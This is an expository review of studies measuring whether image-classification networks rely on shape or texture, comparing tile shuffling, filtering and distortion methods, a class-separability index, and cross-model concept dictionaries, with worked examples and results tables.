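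Few concepts were specific to one model. Those found only in DINOv2 responded to converging perspective lines, tilted views, objects at different depths and the corners of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learned them because its training compares different crops of the same picture. Some concepts found only in SigLIP responded both to an object and to its written name.

Thasarathan and colleagues define a concept's importance as its contribution to reconstructing the activations, not its effect on a class score. If a concept has an average strength of 2 and a decoder vector of length 3, its importance is (2 · 3)² = 36, even if no classification depends on it. They found that concepts active in all models at once tended to be more important, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation follows from how the measures are defined, because a concept that is active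 more often tends to have both a higher average strength and more chances to be active in all models at once.

### Names and settings

With all these methods, someone has to name the concepts by looking at examples. Kondapaneni and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o describe the barbell images. Its descriptions likewise distinguished people lifting weights from equipment, but they were based on the same selection of pictures. If every example shows curly white wool, neither a person nor a language model can tell from the examples whether the concept is curls, whiteness or both.

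The list of concepts also depends on choices made before the analysis. Kondapaneni and colleagues chose ten concepts per class as a compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation, and they warn that the approximation is better for some models than for others. A difference in similarity may therefore partly reflect how well ten concepts describe each network.

Thasarathan and colleagues compared their shared dictionary with autoencoders trained on each model separately, counting two concepts as a match if their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Only 38% of the concepts matched for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP, although concepts that were frequently active in all three models matched more often. The researchers take the low shares as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. The low shares could also mean that autoencoders find somewhat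 different concepts each time they are trained. Retraining the shared dictionary from different starting weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

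## Removing shape or texture to measure reliance

A network can prefer a cue without needing it. Suppose wool texture adds 6 points to a network's "sheep" score and a sheep's shape adds 4. If a boat's shape adds 4 points to the "boat" score, the network classifies a cue-conflict image of a boat covered in wool as a sheep, by 6 points to 4. Suppose also that an ordinary photograph of a sheep needs only 3 points for "sheep" to beat every other class. Either cue is then enough, so removing the texture doesn't change the classification. If the photograph needed 5 points, the network would misclassify it without the texture, but would still classify the cue-conflict image as a sheep.

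In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Burgert and colleagues measured feature reliance, which is how much accuracy a model loses when one kind of feature is removed from ordinary photographs. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. In 2026, another group changed the method of removal and concluded that these networks rely more on texture.

### Shuffling, filtering and greyscale

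Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and aeroplane. Each photograph measured 224 × 224 pixels and appeared in five versions:

- the original
- cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled, to remove global shape
- cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled, to remove local shape as well
- smoothed with a bilateral filter, to remove texture
- converted to greyscale, to remove colour

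A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with less weight on neighbours of a different colour. If a fleece pixel with brightness 200 is next to another fleece pixel at 190 and a grass pixel at 80, their plain average is about 157. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 189.5, so the fleece's curls fade but its border with the grass stays sharp.

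Twenty people each saw every photograph once, in one of the five versions. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by noise. Participants then chose a category from a list of names or answered "not clear". The original cue-conflict study used silhouette icons instead of names.

A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than half of the total probability. The table gives retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

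| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
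| DeiT | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The 6 × 6 shuffle lowered accuracy the most, both for people and for every model. The standard ResNet50 kept 28% of its accuracy under this shuffle and 80% under the texture filter. CLIP's results were closest to people's in every condition except greyscale, where EfficientNet's were slightly closer.

The probability threshold of one half holds the networks to a stricter standard than the participants, because a network that ranks the right category first with a probability of 45% gets no credit. Counting the top category instead raises the standard ResNet50's score under the 6 × 6 shuffle from 0.28 to 0.36 and ConvNeXtV2's from 0.65 to 0.75. Burgert and colleagues describe the two sets of results as nearly identical, and the order of the conditions is the same, but the gap between ConvNeXtV2 and people, who scored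 0.76, almost disappears.

The term "local shape" also overstates what the 6 × 6 shuffle removes. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so an eye or the bend of an ear can survive inside it. The shuffle removes any contour or arrangement of parts larger than a tile, along with coarse textures such as wide stripes.

### The effect of the training recipe

The two ResNet50 networks have the same architecture and 25.6 million parameters each. The standard one trained for 100 passes through ImageNet, with images altered only by random cropping and mirroring. The modern one trained for 600 passes with much heavier alterations, including CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and mixes their labels in proportion. The modern network's ImageNet accuracy is 80.4%, compared with 74.2% for the standard one.

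Modern training reduced ResNet50's accuracy loss under the 6 × 6 shuffle from 72% to 38% of its original accuracy, and under the texture filter from 20% to 13%. Under the shuffle, the ViT kept only about two percentage points more of its original accuracy than the modern ResNet50, although it is more than three times as large and was trained on more photographs. If the ViT had been compared only with the standard ResNet50, the transformer design would have seemed responsible for a difference that training alone can produce.

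Burgert and colleagues note that EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 still depend heavily on local shape despite modern training. They suggest that architecture or limited capacity may be responsible. Another possible explanation is CutMix. According to their list of training settings, four networks were trained without it, and these kept between 22% and 42% of their accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle, while the eight trained with it kept between 44% and 76%. This is only a correlation among twelve networks that differ in many other ways. The researchers also had to compile the list from papers and code, and they could confirm that Swin and CLIP used CutMix but don't list how strongly.

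CutMix could help with shuffled photographs simply because it trains the network on straight, artificial edges and fragments of objects, and shuffled photographs contain many of both. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overlap between training and test as a limitation.

A test without tiles suggests that practice with edges is not the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues measured how highly ResNet-50 networks ranked the correct class on images that show only shape or only texture. A network trained with a recipe that shares most settings with the modern one scored 0.83 on shape and 0.67 on texture, compared with 0.56 and 0.57 for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network trained with another recipe, without CutMix, scored 0.84 on shape and 0.60 on texture. Modern training therefore seems to improve the use of both cues, especially shape.

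### Medical images and aerial photographs

Burgert and colleagues also kept the ResNet50 architecture and the standard training alterations fixed and changed the kind of image. They compared five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of aerial and satellite pictures. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled the results so that chance counts as 0 and accuracy on the original images as 1:

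relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

With ten classes, chance is 10%. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the relative accuracy is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

Networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy from shuffling and little from the texture filter or greyscale. On the medical images, the largest losses generally came from removing colour, which matters for stained tissue and skin lesions. The exception was chest X-rays, which have no colour. The texture filter reduced accuracy moderately on tissue and blood cells but only slightly on skin lesions and retinas. On the aerial pictures, the texture filter reduced accuracy in all five datasets, and by more than in the other two domains. Greyscale also reduced accuracy noticeably on these pictures.

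These differences make sense given the classes, since a field has no characteristic outline and a shuffled picture of farmland still looks like farmland. But the filter may also remove more than texture from aerial pictures. A house in them can be only a few pixels wide, so a filter that averages over about 12 pixels may erase its shape as well as the texture of its roof. Part of the apparent reliance on texture in aerial pictures could therefore be reliance on very small shapes.

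Networks for aerial pictures that started from ImageNet weights lost up to 7% more from shuffling and up to 20% less from removing texture or colour. So a network can carry some of its reliance on shape from one domain to another.

### Easy photographs and false edges

Most of the 800 photographs were those a ResNet50 had classified most confidently. Such photographs probably contain plenty of evidence of their class, so a network can still classify them correctly without some of it. Removing shape or texture may therefore reduce accuracy less on these photographs than on ordinary ones.

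A further analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes supports this suspicion. Mean relative accuracy across the classes was 0.62 under the texture filter and 0.24 under the 6 × 6 shuffle. The texture filter reduced accuracy far more than in the main experiment, where the standard ResNet50 had a relative accuracy of 0.80. Finer labels probably contributed, since a network needs more detail to tell two breeds of dog apart than to recognise a dog. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than the filter did, both on average and in 88% of the classes. The classes with unusually low reliance on local shape included zebra, corn, stone wall and guacamole.

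Shuffling also creates straight edges, as a side effect, between tiles that don't belong together. To measure the influence of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied only the two-pixel-wide borders between the shuffled tiles onto the intact photograph. The table compares the accuracy that networks kept on these images with the accuracy they kept under full shuffling.

| Network | 4 × 4, borders only | 4 × 4, shuffled | 8 × 8, borders only | 8 × 8, shuffled |
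|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard training | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that false edges alone don't explain the losses, but the edges cause much of them. For the standard ResNet50, the borders alone caused 42% of the loss from shuffling with the 4 × 4 grid and 49% with the 8 × 8 grid. For the modern ResNet50, the shares were 80% and 68%. The control did not include the 6 × 6 grid, which produced the main result.

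Dividing the shuffled accuracy by the accuracy with borders alone gives a rough correction. For the standard ResNet50, the result is 0.68 with 16 tiles and 0.13 with 64, both still below the 0.80 it kept under the texture filter. The correction may be too large, because the borders also interrupt real contours. With these methods of removal, the standard ResNet50 still loses more from shuffling than from smoothing, but the difference is smaller than before the correction.

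In the control with the 8 × 8 grid, the borders reduced both ResNet50 networks' accuracy almost equally. Under full shuffling, however, the modern network kept 34% of its accuracy and the standard one only 7%. The modern network's advantage on this grid therefore can't come from exposure to straight edges in CutMix training.

### Why 37-pixel tiles are not enough

Shuffling the tiles of the 6 × 6 grid reduced the standard ResNet50's accuracy by nearly three quarters, even though the tiles are slightly larger than the patches BagNet-33 uses. BagNet-33 classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly from separate patches of 33 × 33 pixels.

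The two results are compatible because a BagNet uses overlapping patches from all over the image, and most of them don't fit inside one of the 36 tiles. A 224-pixel image has 192 × 192 = 36,864 positions for a 33-pixel patch. Each 37-pixel tile has room for 5 × 5 of them, so the 36 tiles together hold 900. Only about 2% of the patches fall within a single tile, and the other 98% cross a false edge and mix pieces of unrelated tiles. With 17-pixel patches, about 37% would remain intact. Even BagNet-33 might therefore do badly on these shuffled images, although nobody seems to have reported the test.

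An ordinary ResNet-50 has a much larger receptive field than a BagNet, so almost everything its later layers compute crosses tile borders. It also appears to use larger patterns. On the shape-only images of Kim and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored 0.56 and BagNet-33 scored 0.24. Their texture scores were 0.57 and 0.80, respectively. Across convolutional networks, receptive field size and shape score had a correlation of 0.94, though Kim and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that one causes the other.

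In Brendel and Bethge's earlier experiment, scrambling images without creating false edges harmed VGG-16 much less than shuffling tiles harmed the standard ResNet50. The networks differ, and the earlier experiment used a more lenient measure, but the contrast is another reason to think that tile borders matter. A network trained on whole photographs apparently can't extract from shuffled tiles the information that a BagNet finds in small patches.

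### Putting the damage on one scale

A shuffle that removes shape may be stronger or weaker than a filter that removes texture. Burgert and colleagues checked their methods with a texture score based on fine detail and a shape score based on edge structure, each scaled so that the original photograph scores 1. The bilateral filter reduced the texture score to 0.52, and the 6 × 6 shuffle reduced the shape score to 0.18. Because the two scales differ, the scores can't be used to compare how much useful information the two methods removed.

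In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues (a different group from the one that searched for minimal sufficient explanations) objected mainly that a large loss of accuracy may mean either that the network relies on a feature or that the method destroyed more information about the class. In their example, moving a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape scores, although the object is as recognisable as before.

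Their alternative is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder it becomes to tell the categories apart. It does not use the networks under test. A fixed procedure turns each image into a list of wavelet features, and a statistical method finds the directions in which the 16 categories are best separated. Separability J is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them:

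J = S_B / S_W

S_B adds up the squared distance of each category's mean from the overall mean, once for every image in the category. S_W adds up the squared distance of each image from its own category's mean. The index compares altered images with clean ones:

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

Suppose there is only one direction. Two sheep photographs lie at 1 and 3 along it, and two boat photographs lie at 7 and 9. The category means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5.

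| Images | Sheep | Boats | S_B | S_W | J | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 36 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Blurred | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Distorted | 0.5, 3.5 | 6.5, 9.5 | 36 | 9 | 4 | 0.56 |

In this example, blur moves the categories closer together and distortion spreads out each category. Both leave 4/9 of the original separability, so they count as equally damaging on the index.

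Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 photographs by the same protocol as Burgert and colleagues but used different methods to remove texture and shape. To remove texture, they used Gaussian blur, which smooths across edges as well as within surfaces. To remove shape, they used grid distortion, which shifts the points of a grid and stretches the image smoothly between them without creating tile borders. They varied the strength of each and compared the networks' accuracy at equal SDI. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as stronger reliance on texture.

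### What caused the reversal

Matching the damage was probably not the main reason for the new result. Jiang and colleagues also report retained accuracy at one representative strength of each method, before matching.

| Network | Blur (%) | Distortion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 64.1 | 72.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4 | 74.5 |
| EfficientNet | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
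| Mean of five transformers | 83.6 | 84.2 |

Four of the five convolutional networks already lost more from blur before the index was applied, so the change of methods alone had reversed most of the comparison. Of the two changes, replacing shuffling was probably more important. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur, with rotated tiles instead of shuffled ones, and found much the same pattern as before.

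Grid distortion reduced accuracy much less than shuffling did, even though it disrupted shape more as measured by edge direction, with a score of 0.015 against 0.147. ResNet50 kept 72% of its accuracy under distortion, while the standard ResNet50 kept 28% under the 6 × 6 shuffle. The two networks may have been trained differently, but the gap is large. A distorted sheep still has a continuous outline, with its head attached to its neck. A network can depend heavily on connected contours and still tolerate bent ones, so distortion and shuffling measure reliance on different aspects of shape.

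The index may partly measure how far an image has moved from its original, regardless of what happened to the information about its class. Jiang and colleagues kept up to 512 components of the wavelet features, then fitted the category directions to the same 800 photographs on which they measured clean separability. With so many components, the procedure can separate the photographs partly by chance. Even with randomly assigned labels, a fit using all 512 components would attribute about 512/799, or 64%, of the variation along its directions to differences between categories. Altering the photographs disturbs this chance separation as well as any separation based on real class information.

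Two details of the features could also bias the comparison between blur and distortion. The procedure shrinks every photograph from 224 to 128 pixels before computing the features, which removes the finest detail from clean and altered images alike. The SDI therefore misses some of the damage from blur that still affects the networks. The features also depend on position, so moving a photograph by five pixels would probably change them, and distortion moves nearly everything in the image. Both effects would pair a strong blur with a weak distortion at the same SDI, which would make texture seem more important than it is. Jiang and colleagues found broadly consistent trends with three other measures of separability, but these would share the problem if they used the same features.

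Fitting the directions to a separate set of photographs would remove the accidental separation, and using the full resolution would include the finest detail. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods, models, photographs and features they used.

The 2025 data also include human accuracy, which gives another way to compare the difficulty of the shuffle and the filter. People kept 76% of their accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle and 98% under the texture filter, so the shuffle was much harder for them. The 3 × 3 shuffle, at 97%, matches the filter much better. When those two are compared, the standard ResNet50 kept 83% of its accuracy under the shuffle and 80% under the filter. All of the twelve networks except EfficientNet lost slightly more from the filter. The comparison is crude because people were almost perfect in both conditions, and it assumes that human vision is a neutral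 standard. Still, it suggests that the large gap between shape and texture in the 2025 results depends on how finely the photographs were cut.

The evidence about transformers is stronger. Transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both blur and distortion, although distortion separated the two groups clearly only at high SDI. Jiang and colleagues also used the networks' features to predict brain activity in eight people who had viewed the original photographs. When the networks received altered photographs, the predictions worsened less for transformers. However, the transformers' training varied widely, and the ResNet50 comparison shows how much training can affect the results.

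### Other objections

Kim and colleagues tested whether the 2025 suppression method detects training meant to favour shape. They expected networks trained on stylised images to rely more on shape, but the method apparently showed a shift towards texture. This is a problem for measuring preference, but less so for measuring reliance, because a network that has learned to use shape well may also cope better with damaged shape. Only three networks had this kind of training. Kim and colleagues also object to scores that combine shape and texture into a ratio, but Burgert and colleagues report the two losses separately.

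Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, defends the older view that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. He objects that suppression never removes a cue completely, which Burgert and colleagues also acknowledge. To compare the two approaches directly, he trained small networks on 28 × 28 pixel images in which squares always had stripes and circles always had dots, so either cue was enough to solve the task. When he swapped the patterns, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

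In this experiment, preference and reliance agree, so the disagreement between the larger studies isn't inevitable. Kayyam attributes the texture bias to the convolutional architecture and argues that more data or altered training images would not fix it. His results make this doubtful, because a vision transformer and a simple network without any convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Stripes and dots may be easier to learn than outlines in such small pictures. The texture-only pictures were also textured from edge to edge, so they contained more texture than the training pictures.
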